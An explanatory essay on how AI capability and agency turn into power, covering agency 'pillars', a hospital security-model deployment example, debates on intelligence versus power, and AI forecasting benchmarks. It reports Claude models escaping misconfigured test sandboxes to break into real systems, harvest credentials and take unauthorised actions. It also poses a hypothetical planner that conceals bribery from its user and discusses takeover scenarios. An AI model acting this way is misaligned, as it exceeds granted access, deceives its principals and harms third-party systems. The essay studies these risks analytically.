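# How AI capability and agency combine into power, and the case for limiting agency

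## What capability, agency and power mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write software, answer medical questions, search for security flaws and operate other computer programs. How much a system changes the world depends partly on how well it reasons, but also on what people connect it to and how long they leave it to work alone. A language model that only answers questions affects events through the people who read its answers, whereas the same model, left unsupervised with a company's bank login, could move the money itself. Researchers in AI safety and AI governance use *capability* to mean how well a system can do tasks and *agency* to mean, roughly, how far it pursues goals and acts by itself. They ask how the two combine into power, and whether that power goes to the system's users, the company that built it or the system itself.

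What counts as agency has become a practical question because companies now sell "agents". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that performs complex tasks, uses tools and interacts with its environment to pursue goals "with little to no human oversight". This definition combines properties that can vary separately, such as tool use and freedom from oversight. A system with a hundred tools and a supervisor who watches every use of them poses very different risks from a system with no tools and no supervisor.

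### Intelligence and capability

Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and use it to reason, predict and plan. A doctor who diagnoses a rare disease from scattered symptoms is using intelligence, whether or not anyone treats the patient.

Capability is what a system can do when someone asks it to and equips it for the job. Evaluators measure it task by task, so a model that reliably translates legal contracts in tests has the capability to translate contracts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* ties capabilities to performance "in specific conditions". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) counts as capabilities the things a system can do under ideal conditions, with the best prompting and enough resources. It calls what a system tends to do in ordinary use its propensities.

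In an evaluation reprinted by OODA Loop, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when "explicitly directed and given network access to do so". Without network access, the model would be just as capable but could not carry out such attacks. A capability score therefore describes the most a system can do, and how close it comes to that in a particular setting depends on conditions such as its instructions and access.

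### The three pillars of agency

The most useful account of those other things comes from *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). The paper argues that the race to build general-purpose agents could end in people losing control of them, and it proposes a "Scientist AI" that would estimate probabilities instead of pursuing goals. To explain what such a system would lack, the paper first defines agency. It starts with the rational agent of decision theory, which has beliefs and preferences and picks whichever action has the best expected result. Real systems only approximate this, so the paper keeps the central idea, choice, and describes three "pillars" of agency, each a matter of degree: affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence.

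Affordances are the actions open to a system in a given deployment, which depend on its tools, credentials, money and network access. The word comes from the psychologist James Gibson, who used it for what an environment offers a particular creature. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives the example of a chair, which affords sitting to an adult and climbing to a toddler. For an AI system, an email account affords sending messages. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the lower limit with locked-in syndrome, which leaves a person conscious but almost completely paralysed. They put such a person's affordances at zero, however intelligent they are. That is slightly too low, since many people with the condition can signal with their eyes, and being able to communicate with someone who will listen is also an affordance.

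Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system picks its outputs because of the outcomes they bring about. A chess program is goal-directed because it selects moves that make a win more likely. In the paper's terms, a goal breaks a symmetry, because nothing favours winning over losing until someone supplies the goal. Training a classifier only to give accurate probabilities introduces no such bias, but artificially giving one category twice the weight of another does.

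On this account, a language model that has only learned to continue human text has no goal of its own. Developers usually add goal-directedness afterwards by training the model to follow instructions and to produce answers that people rate highly. Even without that training, a goal can come from the *scaffold*, the ordinary software that feeds the model inputs and runs its tool calls and loops. The scaffold can write the goal into every input. So anyone judging a product's goal-directedness has to look at the scaffold as well as the model.

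The intelligence pillar covers knowledge, memory and reasoning. Bengio and colleagues include it because a system with a richer picture of the world can choose more precise and better-aimed actions. They claim that a system needs all three pillars to pose the dangers they describe, so eliminating any one of them would deal with most, though not all, kinds of loss-of-control risk. Each pillar comes in degrees, so in practice a designer will usually reduce one rather than eliminate it, and how much reduction is enough remains an open question.

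Bengio and colleagues count intelligence as part of agency, so by their definition a smarter system is more agentic even when its tools, goals and supervision stay the same. This makes it hard to ask whether a more intelligent system should get less agency. From here on, *agency* therefore means goal-directedness, affordances and autonomy taken together, but not intelligence. This departs less from their view than it may seem, because in their conclusion they look for AI that keeps its general intelligence but is non-agentic because it lacks affordances and goal-directedness.

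Autonomy, which is not one of the three pillars, is how long and how widely a system may act without a person's approval. A delivery robot that may cross a city alone has more autonomy than one whose operator must confirm every road crossing. Autonomy needs its own name because an owner can change it without changing the system's tools or goals. Tools, goals and autonomy all affect agency, so a travel assistant that searches for the cheapest route, has the customer's credit card and books without asking has more agency than one that only lists flights, even if the same model runs both.

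*Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) instead treats "agenticness" as a spectrum with four conditions: interactivity, autonomy, adaptability and normativity. Intelligence is not one of them, though adaptability surely overlaps with it. None of these accounts requires a system to be conscious. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) notes that AI researchers set looser conditions for agency than researchers who study human behaviour do. It draws on a functional test of whether a system would adapt its behaviour if it were aware that its decisions affected the world differently.

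Agency is worrying mainly when combined with misalignment, which means that a system pursues outcomes its developers or users did not intend. A coding assistant asked to fix a program is misaligned in a small way if it deletes the failing tests instead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that the relevant intentions may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, so a system can do what its user wants and still conflict with everyone else's wishes.

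An AI system can also malfunction without pursuing an unintended goal. Stix and colleagues cite early language models that explained the word "distribute" when users asked about one very rare string of characters. They class this as a pure malfunction, and they think such malfunctions would still occur occasionally even if researchers solved alignment.

### Three senses of power

Political theorists distinguish power *to*, the ability to bring about outcomes, from power *over*, the ability to make other people comply. Thomas Hobbes defined power in the first sense, as a person's present means to obtain some future good, and Hanna Pitkin pointed out that the word is related to the French *pouvoir*, to be able. Max Weber used the second sense, defining power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out their will "despite resistance". So did Robert Dahl, for whom A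 has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B would not otherwise do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) describes both traditions and a dispute about how they relate. Some theorists, including Steven Lukes in his later work, treat power over people as one kind of power to do things, while Pitkin and others hold that the two are different concepts and that merging them is a mistake.

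Below, *power* without a preposition means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, including against resistance. A government has power in this sense if it can build a railway, close a border and collect a tax from unwilling people. Mathematical definitions of power are meant to capture roughly the same idea. Power over other people needs to be tracked separately, because power in the general sense can grow without it. If an AI system helps every farmer in a region grow more wheat, each farmer can do more without necessarily gaining power over a neighbour. If only one landowner has the system, that landowner may gain power over the others.

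Lukes also insists that power is a potential, which its holder may never use. An AI system that has caused no harm in a year of operation may therefore have held a great deal of power throughout.

Authority is recognised permission to act or to direct others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) describes a workplace manager whose authority extends only to specifying employees' duties. The manager can decide which task comes first, but may have no authority to decide whether a task is too dangerous or immoral to do. The entry also distinguishes practical authorities, whose directives are reasons to act, from theoretical authorities, such as a doctor whose diagnosis is a reason to believe something. An AI system that people trust for diagnoses could acquire theoretical authority without anyone giving it the right to order a blood test.

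An AI system's authority can be wider or narrower than its power. Stix and colleagues describe one system that can technically reach a social media site but lacks permission to post there, and another that has permission to post but can't reach the site. An AI system normally gets its authority from its *principal*, the person or body on whose behalf it acts, and there are limits to what a principal can hand over. For example, a company can authorise a model to probe the company's own servers but has no right to authorise an attack on a competitor's.

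### One model, four deployments

Suppose a hospital wants to check its patient-records software for flaws that an intruder could exploit, and it has a model that is good at finding them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes one such model, which is general-purpose and "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". The hospital can deploy its model in four ways.

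| Deployment | What the model can reach | When a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Answering | Only the text of its replies | Before anything happens, since people do all the acting |
| Approved steps | Tools on the hospital's network | Before each step |
| Sealed | A copy of the software, with no outside connection | After the run, on reading the results |
| Live | The real systems, with working credentials | Before the run starts, and then not until it ends |

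The model is identical in every row, and so is its capability. What differs is its agency, and with it the distribution of power.

In the answering deployment, an engineer pastes in some code and gets back a description of a flaw. The model changes only what the engineer knows, but that gives the engineer the power to repair the flaw or exploit it. This gain can be large. Anthropic notes that only a few skilled experts could once do such work, and that AI has sharply cut the cost, effort and expertise it takes. A beginner plausibly gains more than a specialist who might have found the flaw anyway. The developer also gains some power if it runs the service, because it can decide who gets an account and which questions the model should refuse.

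Letting the model act with approval at each step gives it more affordances. The model proposes a command, the engineer approves it, and the scaffold runs it. The hospital gets through the work faster and keeps a veto, but the veto's effectiveness depends on the engineer. An engineer who approves two hundred commands in a morning without following them has full authority over the model but limited power over it. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated systems without enough scrutiny, makes this a realistic worry.

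The sealed deployment gives the model more autonomy. For two days it can read and run the code, form a guess about a weakness, test the guess and start again without anyone's approval. The scaffold gives it the same instruction throughout, so the whole system is also more goal-directed than one that answers a question and stops. The hospital gets a list of flaws with a demonstration of each. The model can do almost anything inside the sealed environment, which engineers call a sandbox, but very little outside it. Bengio and colleagues caution that a system in a sandbox still has some affordances because it interacts with its human operators. In this case, someone at the hospital will read the list and probably act on it.

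The live deployment combines the long unsupervised run with real passwords and a real network. If all goes well, the hospital gains the most here, because the model can repair a flaw within an hour of finding it. It is also the only one of the four deployments in which the model holds much power, since it can alter the hospital's systems before anyone has a chance to object. Patients depend on what it does, though nobody consulted them. The developer may also gain power over the hospital if the hospital comes to rely on a service that the developer can switch off. A criminal who ran the same model with stolen passwords would have the same affordances as the hospital without its authority.

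A test environment that is meant to be sealed can be connected to live systems without anyone noticing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, after a misconfigured test environment let them reach the internet. Anthropic later identified a fourth. In one case, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a software package from the model ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, where the code collected credentials and used them to get into further infrastructure, so the model's initial affordances led to new ones.

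After failing to reach its fictional target, another model in the tests scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. But during part of its run, it worked out that it was in a cloud account unconnected to the exercise and stopped. An observer who knew only the model's capability and access could not have predicted whether it would break in or stop.

Even when people deliberately give a system access to something, they do not authorise every use of it. Anthropic reports that in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, the testers connected Claude Mythos 5 to the internet on purpose, and the model took a series of actions there that nobody had authorised.

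## Whether intelligence brings power by itself

The hospital's model was equally intelligent in all four deployments, and its power changed with its access and supervision. But some researchers think a sufficiently intelligent system would gain money, access and helpers on its own, whatever limits people had set. Others think power depends mostly on things that intelligence can't supply alone, such as legal authority and other people's trust. If they are right, people could build very intelligent systems and still decide how much power those systems get.

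### A dispute about definitions

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a widely used definition of intelligence: an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) adopts it and concludes that if two agents of very different intelligence want incompatible things in a shared environment, the more intelligent one will typically get its way.

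The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, recalls giving someone much the same definition of intelligence. The other person asked whether this made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concluded that he had defined power instead, and that by this standard Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Limiting intelligence to abstract reasoning avoids that result, but then its link to power looks weak, since physicists don't run the world.

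Patel's objection is stronger against the everyday version of the definition than against Legg and Hutter's own. They score an agent on how well it would do across many environments, whereas Stalin's power came from one, the Soviet Communist Party of the 1920s. He might have done no better than average as a fisherman or a chemist. But this defence of their definition also weakens the review's conclusion about conflict. An agent with the highest overall score can still lose in a particular environment if its rival already commands the police there.

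If intelligence means only the ability to learn and reason, whether it brings power is an empirical question. In Patel's view, power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to collaborate. Trump, for example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider his government legitimate. Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy are misleading because their designers made them to reward strategic reasoning. He accepts that an AI system could seek power, but claims that training AI systems on valuable tasks such as coding does not make them much more powerful. Whether having goals would push an AI system to seek power is a separate dispute. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) finds the leading arguments that it would too weak to support fears of human disempowerment.

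Coding doesn't fit his argument well. A computer gives access to whoever supplies the right input, so a system that is good at finding software flaws can take control of machines without winning anyone's trust. The Claude models that broke into real systems during Anthropic's security tests didn't need legitimacy, although they did need a network connection, which people had given them by mistake.

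### What the IQ figures support

Patel's main evidence comes from the economist Garett Jones. Patel says a person's IQ correlates only modestly with their income, while a nation's average IQ correlates strongly with how well the nation does. He attributes this to spillovers, because smarter societies save more, cooperate more and can coordinate to build things like semiconductors.

*National IQ and National Productivity* (Jones, 2011) reports that 15 extra IQ points go with about 15% higher wages within a country, but 150% higher productivity across countries. In Instituto Strom's *Hive Mind* (2018), the interviewer cited Jones's earlier work as finding that each point goes with about 1% higher wages and 6% higher national income, and Jones agreed. Over 15 points, those figures compound to roughly the same totals.

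One of his explanations uses Michael Kremer's "O-ring" theory of production, named after the seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. In some work, a single mistake ruins the whole product. Suppose a job has two steps, and its output is the quality of the first worker multiplied by the quality of the second. Suppose also that an economy has two workers of quality 1 and two of quality 0.5. If each good worker is paired with a weaker one, the two teams produce 0.5 each, or 1 in total. If the good workers are paired with each other, they produce 1 and the weaker pair produces 0.25, for a total of 1.25. Small differences in quality matter more in longer jobs. Workers who get each step right 99% of the time will finish a hundred-step job without error about 37% of the time, but workers who get each step right 95% of the time will do so less than 1% of the time.

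Jones also argues that patient people save more and that intelligent voters favour markets. The claim that matters most for Patel is that intelligence *causes* cooperation. Jones gathered dozens of studies in which American students played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game that tempts each player to betray the other. At universities where average admissions scores were 100 points higher, students cooperated 5 to 8% more. In later experiments, a pair's combined IQ predicted cooperation five times as well as either player's IQ.

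This fits Patel's numbers but not his contrast between intelligence and trust. If intelligence makes people more trustworthy and better at cooperating, it does bring power, though mostly to groups. Patel's own example shows the same thing. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, while Britain, which had many people like him, acquired an empire.

The national figures are also much less reliable than the wage figures. They rely on averages that the psychologist Richard Lynn collected, partly from whichever classrooms researchers could access. Jones mentions a study of arsenic in Bangladesh whose researchers were reluctant to report IQ points because no one had standardised a test for the country. Causation may also run the other way, since wealth buys better food and cleaner water, which seem to raise scores. Jones replies that East Asian countries already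 scored above 100 before they grew rich. This suggests that wealth isn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of intelligence, and Jones accepts that other factors may matter.

The economist Arnold Kling, in *Great Minds and Hive Minds*, suspects a statistical artefact. If you sort a thousand random people into fifty groups by IQ and compare the groups' average incomes, the correlation will be far higher than it was among individuals, because individual luck averages out. Kling is right about correlations, which are what Patel cites, but averaging can't explain how 15% becomes 150%, because it removes the scatter around a trend without making the trend steeper. A better objection to Jones's figures, from a review on the economics site Econlib, is that IQ predicts job performance better than pay, perhaps because norms of fairness narrow pay differences within a country.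 If so, wages understate what intelligent workers contribute, and the gap Jones wants to explain is smaller than it looks.

Even if all the figures were accurate, they would describe only humans, and people with higher test scores may also tend to be more patient and honest. A developer could train an AI system that reasons very well without being patient or honest.

### Copies, combined skills and other species

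If intelligence gives power mainly to groups, it matters that an AI system can easily become a group. A commenter on Patel's essay points out that a model can copy itself, transfer memories and share weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour). A reply to Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum describes a scenario in which thousands of nearly identical copies pursue the same goals in ways that people could not prevent or perhaps even detect.

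The cost of running so many copies is falling. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Genewein and colleagues think some costly AI projects could become cheap, including a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and "tournaments" in which many agents compare ideas for new uses of existing drugs.

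So copies can coordinate, at least when a company sets them one task and pays for the computers. But they can also work against each other, as when a buyer and a seller both negotiate through the same model. Copies also tend to make the same mistakes, so they are worse at checking one another than a varied group of people would be. This matters in an O-ring job with many steps, where one missed error can ruin the whole result.

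The Forum reply also argues that human power is divided because human skills are. A great physicist may understand little about politics, and a president may not know what physics would let a government build. An AI system could understand both. This seems plausible, since developers train language models on text about nearly everything. But an AI with a president's political instincts would still lack the office, and would have to win authority or work through someone who had it. Human outsiders sometimes manage this, so starting without an office is a real obstacle but not a permanent one.

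Another reply is that comparisons between people tell us little about whether intelligence brings power, because people are so similar. Trump and a physicist differ far less from each other than either does from a chimpanzee, and humans now decide whether chimpanzees keep their forests. In the 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman attribute that gap more to our ability to pass on knowledge than to the intelligence of any one brain. Our brains are much the same as those of our hunter-gatherer ancestors, but we have increased economic output about 10,000-fold. Newton got further than Archimedes because he was born later and had more to build on.

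They are probably right about Newton, but culture is a weaker reason to be reassured about AI. A chimpanzee raised in a library learns no physics, so using what others have written down takes a certain kind of mind, and an AI system gets much of that written record during training. The comparison between species also breaks down because humans build AI systems, choose what to teach them and pay for their electricity, while chimpanzees did nothing similar for humans.

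### Where prediction runs out

Barak and Edelman's main argument is that greater intelligence gives less of an advantage the further ahead a plan reaches. They call a goal short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits, as they can with a bridge design or a piece of software. A long-term goal requires a strategy whose value becomes clear only after someone has carried it out, such as a plan to maximise a company's value over ten years. Complicated forecasting models beat simple ones at predicting tomorrow's weather, but their advantage shrinks as the forecast reaches further ahead, until a rough average does just as well. They expect the same in business and politics, where outcomes also depend on many unpredictable people. They therefore think AI would have a much larger advantage over humans in engineering than in running a company.

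This matters for loss of control because people will have AI too. Barak and Edelman imagine a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing against a firm run entirely by AI. To take over, AI systems with long-term goals would have to outclass people helped by powerful short-term AI systems, not just people as we are now.

As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite cognitive scores from the Swedish army's entrance tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, while chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored only about 0.85 above. They say that if raw reasoning were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, around three standard deviations above average.

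That standard is too demanding. If these executives were the top thousandth of the population on some scale of power, and both power and cognitive scores followed a bell curve, their average power would be about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean. An average cognitive score of 0.85 would then imply a correlation of about 0.25 between the two, which is modest but not negligible. The scores also rise with company size, from 0.4 for firms with 10 to 24 employees to 0.6 for the middle group and 0.85 for the largest. Intelligence seems to be one of many things that help people get to the top.

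Parts of the essay are out of date. Barak and Edelman wrote when GPT-3 was a leading model, and they said that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, had achieved very little outside games and other simple settings. Developers have since used it widely to train models in mathematics, programming and tool use. Genewein and colleagues list AI achievements that include translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks and finding nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel that would let an ordinary user gain higher privileges.

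Those results don't refute the essay's central claim, though. People can check a proof or a translated program when it is finished, so the work counts as short-term by Barak and Edelman's definition however long it takes. One commenter on the essay objected to that classification because scientists have long-term strategies too. Richard Hamilton, for example, outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before anyone could know whether it would work, and Grigori Perelman completed it. An AI system that can carry out large research projects may be acquiring some of the skill that Barak and Edelman reserve for executives.

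A bigger problem with inferring safety from unpredictability is that a system can gain an advantage by reacting sooner than others, even if it sees no further ahead. If nobody can predict a market beyond next month, a firm that revises its plans every hour will probably do better than one that revises them every quarter. Humans with AI help could keep up, but perhaps only by letting their own systems act without waiting for approval. Competition would then push people to give AI more autonomy even if no AI system ever had a better long-term plan.

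### Physical limits and slow institutions

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, objects to the idea that greater computing intelligence would bring unlimited power over the physical world. His paper *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes such intelligence as an illusion that distracts policymakers. He stresses physical and economic limits. A computer needs electricity, chips and repairs, and it needs machinery to move anything.

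Genewein and colleagues, who take superintelligence seriously, agree that it would not be omnipotent. They define it loosely as a system more capable than large organisations of humans, and they don't assume that it could cure ageing or reshape matter at will. The remaining disagreement is about how much these limits protect people. Falling costs weaken the economic limits. The physical limits make it much harder for an AI system to build a power station than to empty a bank account. Someone with money can also pay others to do physical work, as most powerful humans do.

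In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Modern humans are biologically similar to prehistoric ones but vastly more powerful, because they have better technology. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another technology that adds to what people can do. Much alignment research tries to make powerful systems behave well, but Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from becoming powerful in the first place. They think people have many opportunities to do so, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. Factories, for example, needed decades to benefit much from electricity, since owners had to redesign the buildings and the work.

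Electricity and the internet are "normal" technologies in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. Both transformed societies, but only as fast as people and organisations could change. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that benchmark scores can exaggerate how useful AI is in practice, because the easiest tasks to score are often not the ones that matter most in a job. For example, a model that passes the bar exam may still be unable to do a lawyer's work.

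This argument still holds after the advances of 2026 because it doesn't depend on AI staying weak. The best-known results do come from tasks where success can be checked, by running a proof-checking program or testing translated code. However, some of the tasks most relevant to power can be checked too. A system can check whether a password worked and whether an account holds more money than it did the day before.

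Slow institutions also delay some kinds of power more than others. A hospital may take two years to approve an AI system for its wards, but a thief using the same model doesn't need approval, and neither does a system that exceeds its instructions. Slow organisations may also be easier to attack, because they take longer to fix their software. Narayanan and Kapoor seem aware of this problem, since their policy advice centres on resilience, which is society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

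Patel's prediction makes the institutional barrier look weaker. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else by ordinary capitalist means, rather than one AI to outthink the world. A firm already has a legal identity, contracts, a bank account and customers who trust it. If its owners replace the staff with AI systems one department at a time, those systems can use the firm's authority without earning any of their own.

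### Measuring influence instead of general intelligence

If general intelligence is only loosely connected to power, safety researchers may be focusing on the wrong property. *Defining dangerous AI* (2025) argues that the usual concept of artificial general intelligence ignores how a system's abilities and strategies change when other agents are present. It proposes "power-intelligence", a formal measure of an agent's capacity to exert influence across similar environments that contain other agents. A system that solves every problem in a chemistry exam might score low on this measure, while one that reliably gets its way in negotiations would score high.

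On this account, a system with high power-intelligence is dangerous only if its relations with other agents also give it a reason to harm them. The paper distinguishes competition, dependence and complementarity, in which agents do better together. A system that depends on people to run its data centres has a reason to keep them alive and cooperative. If robots took over the work, it could lose that reason and become more dangerous without any change in its abilities.

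*Not all capabilities will be created equal* makes a similar proposal, which is to watch for AI agents that are better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world, the skill of successful generals and statesmen. This proposal is easier to picture, but it leaves out the incentives. Both proposals assume that influence can be ranked, and *Three Notions of “Power”* gives a reason to doubt that. It separates dominance, bargaining power and the ability to get what you want, and argues that they don't share a single scale. An inventor who can cure her own illness has power that a general lacks, but the general can still have her arrested. One commenter adds that cheap intelligence would make it easier to get what you want but leave dominance as important as ever, because law and taxation depend on it.

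Power-intelligence is still a better target than general intelligence for anyone worried about control, because it is directly about influence. But it is harder to test than exam performance, which can be measured in an afternoon. Testing influence over other agents requires a realistic society, and the results may not carry over to a different one.

### What each side would have to show

People who believe that intelligence brings power by itself need evidence from cases where access stays fixed while intelligence varies. Researchers could give several models of different ability the same small budget and the same few tools in a simulated economy, with rivals who also use AI, and measure what each model controls after a simulated year. If the more intelligent models consistently acquired money, credentials and helpers beyond what they started with, that would be strong evidence against Patel's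 view. Break-ins during security tests are weaker evidence, because the models started with network access and most of their targets had no comparable AI defending them.

Those who think authority and institutions matter more have to show that these barriers hold when removing them is profitable. Barak and Edelman's two firms would be a fair test. If this view is right, the company with human leaders and AI staff should do about as well over several years as the fully automated one. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A clear AI lead in persuasion would especially damage their position, because a system that could persuade people to give it access would not have to wait for institutions to grant it.

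## How predictions and answers give power without action

The hospital's model gave an engineer new power even when it only answered questions. Answers can also change whose expertise people need and who gets to decide. A forecast can change the event it describes because people react to it.

### Prediction, judgement and the right to decide

In *Power and Prediction* (2022), the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb treat recent AI as a fall in the cost of prediction. By prediction they mean using information you have to fill in information you lack. A decision also needs judgement, which is knowing how much each possible result matters. When you decide whether to carry an umbrella, the chance of rain is a prediction, and how much you mind getting wet is a judgement. People usually do both in their heads at once, so the person who can predict is also the one who decides.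 When a machine makes the prediction, someone else can make the judgement.

Suppose a bank earns £10 on each loan that a customer repays and loses £90 on each default. It should lend whenever the chance of default is below 10%. A branch manager who estimates that chance from an interview has discretion, because head office can't easily check the estimate. Once a model estimates the chance of default for every applicant, head office can set one cut-off for all branches. The manager is as skilled as before but no longer decides who gets a loan.

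Easy access to predictions can also let more people make decisions. A newcomer with a navigation app can compete with taxi drivers who spent years learning a city's streets. Power can move towards the centre or away from it, depending on who already had everything they needed except the prediction.

Agrawal and colleagues describe how Flint, Michigan, had to replace its lead water pipes without reliable records of where they were. Researchers built a model to predict which homes had them, and about 80% of the early excavations found pipes that needed replacing. Officials later stopped following the model, partly under pressure to dig in every neighbourhood, and the rate fell to about 15%. The city eventually returned to the model under a court settlement. Without good predictions, nobody could have shown how many needless excavations the officials' choice was causing, so the model gave residents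 and a judge a way to challenge a decision that had belonged to the city.

Prediction and judgement are cleanly separated only when the system reports a probability. If a lending product returns only "decline", whoever set its threshold has already made the judgement, and the bank may not know what that judgement was.

### How well AI systems forecast

Estimating loan defaults is a narrow task with plenty of past data. AI would influence many more decisions if it could forecast elections, wars and prices as well as skilled people do. The usual human benchmark is *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Researchers often compare forecasters by Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives 80% to an event that happens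 scores 0.04 on that question, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The best-known comparison is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. It takes some questions from prediction markets and generates others from databases, such as those of economic statistics. Epoch AI points out that a model can't have learned the answers in training, because nobody knows them yet.

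In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, so the institute projected that they would match superforecasters in late 2026. In November 2025, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) described a system whose accuracy on ForecastBench questions was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. But the superforecasters had answered in 2024, so the system was often forecasting events that had already happened. Researchers who test on past events have to keep later news out of the system's searches, and *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that many admit to leaks.

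The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems had matched superforecasters on the benchmark's regular leaderboard. A system from Cassi AI ranked first, and models from xAI and Google DeepMind were in the same group.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, disputes this result. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. The two sides now answer different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. The company's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that many questions concern weather, sport and finance, where quick access to data helps more than judgement does. It also quotes a superforecaster's worry that one system will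 eventually pass by luck if the institute tests enough of them, though this worry is weaker when systems from three companies pass.

A more damaging criticism is that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price for questions taken from prediction markets. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the 527 forecasters that the benchmark had tested by 11 August. After allowing for the number of tests, none had beaten the price. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close, and a program that copied the price would have done about as well as either. Parity on these questions is therefore weak evidence that an AI system can find something the market has missed.

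The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a fairer contest, where people and bots forecast the same future events in the same season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). They had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. The summer result doesn't prove the teams are equally good, and four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots lost by about 12 points per question, so anyone relying on AI forecasts needs to know which systems are good.

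In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville argued that language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions. By 2026, in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, he considered them close, though he also works with an AI forecasting company. Some developers say their forecasting systems already make money. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander reports one founder's claim that his system turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Alexander believes the claim, but founders whose systems lost money have less reason to publicize their results.

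The best AI systems are therefore roughly level with the best human forecasters on questions of this kind, which is a very large change in a year. They are not clearly ahead, so Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams still holds. But AI forecasts don't need to be better than a professional team's to change who can make well-informed decisions. A small charity that could never afford ten professional forecasters may be able to pay for a subscription, and a minister who used to depend on a department's analysts can get a second opinion the same evening. Traders, however, profit from knowing something that others don't, and if everyone buys the same forecast, market prices will soon reflect it.

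### When the plan is the dangerous part

A good plan gives its reader more than a forecast does, because it also contains judgements about which risks are worth taking. Suppose a user asks a system that only answers questions, but answers them extremely well, for a detailed plan to start a successful drone delivery company. The 934-page plan covers which drones to buy, whom to hire and which city to use for a trial. It also includes bribes for the city's future mayor, described only as gifts.

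The user asked for success and never mentioned the law. Suppose an honest plan has a 98% chance of success and a 2% chance of ordinary failure, while the bribery plan has a 99% chance of success and a 1% chance of prison. If the system counts only success, it picks the bribery plan. But if the user values success at 1, failure at 0 and prison at −10, the honest plan is worth 0.98 and the bribery plan only 0.89. The system can get every probability right and still choose badly if it doesn't account for how bad the user considers prison.

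The same search can lead the system to leave out the word "bribe." The user would not knowingly break the law, so a plan that explains the gifts is less likely to succeed. If the system selects plans by what will happen after this particular user reads them, the user's ignorance helps a plan work. Such a system has almost no affordances and no autonomy, but it is strongly goal-directed, and the user carries out its plans.

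The user still has a valuable veto. They can ask what each step involves, show the plan to a lawyer or have another system check it for crimes. But the veto only protects against problems the user understands, and people usually ask for a plan because they couldn't have written it themselves. A system that lists several plans with their legal risks leaves the user much more of the decision than one that returns only the plan most likely to succeed.

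### The encryption weaknesses of December 2026

The bribery plan gives its user power only if they carry it out, but some knowledge gives its holder power before anyone uses it. AI companies recently acquired such knowledge. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer encryption methods that rest on different mathematics and should withstand attacks by quantum computers. The agency said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. In a joint statement that day, the NSA and two other agencies said these advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

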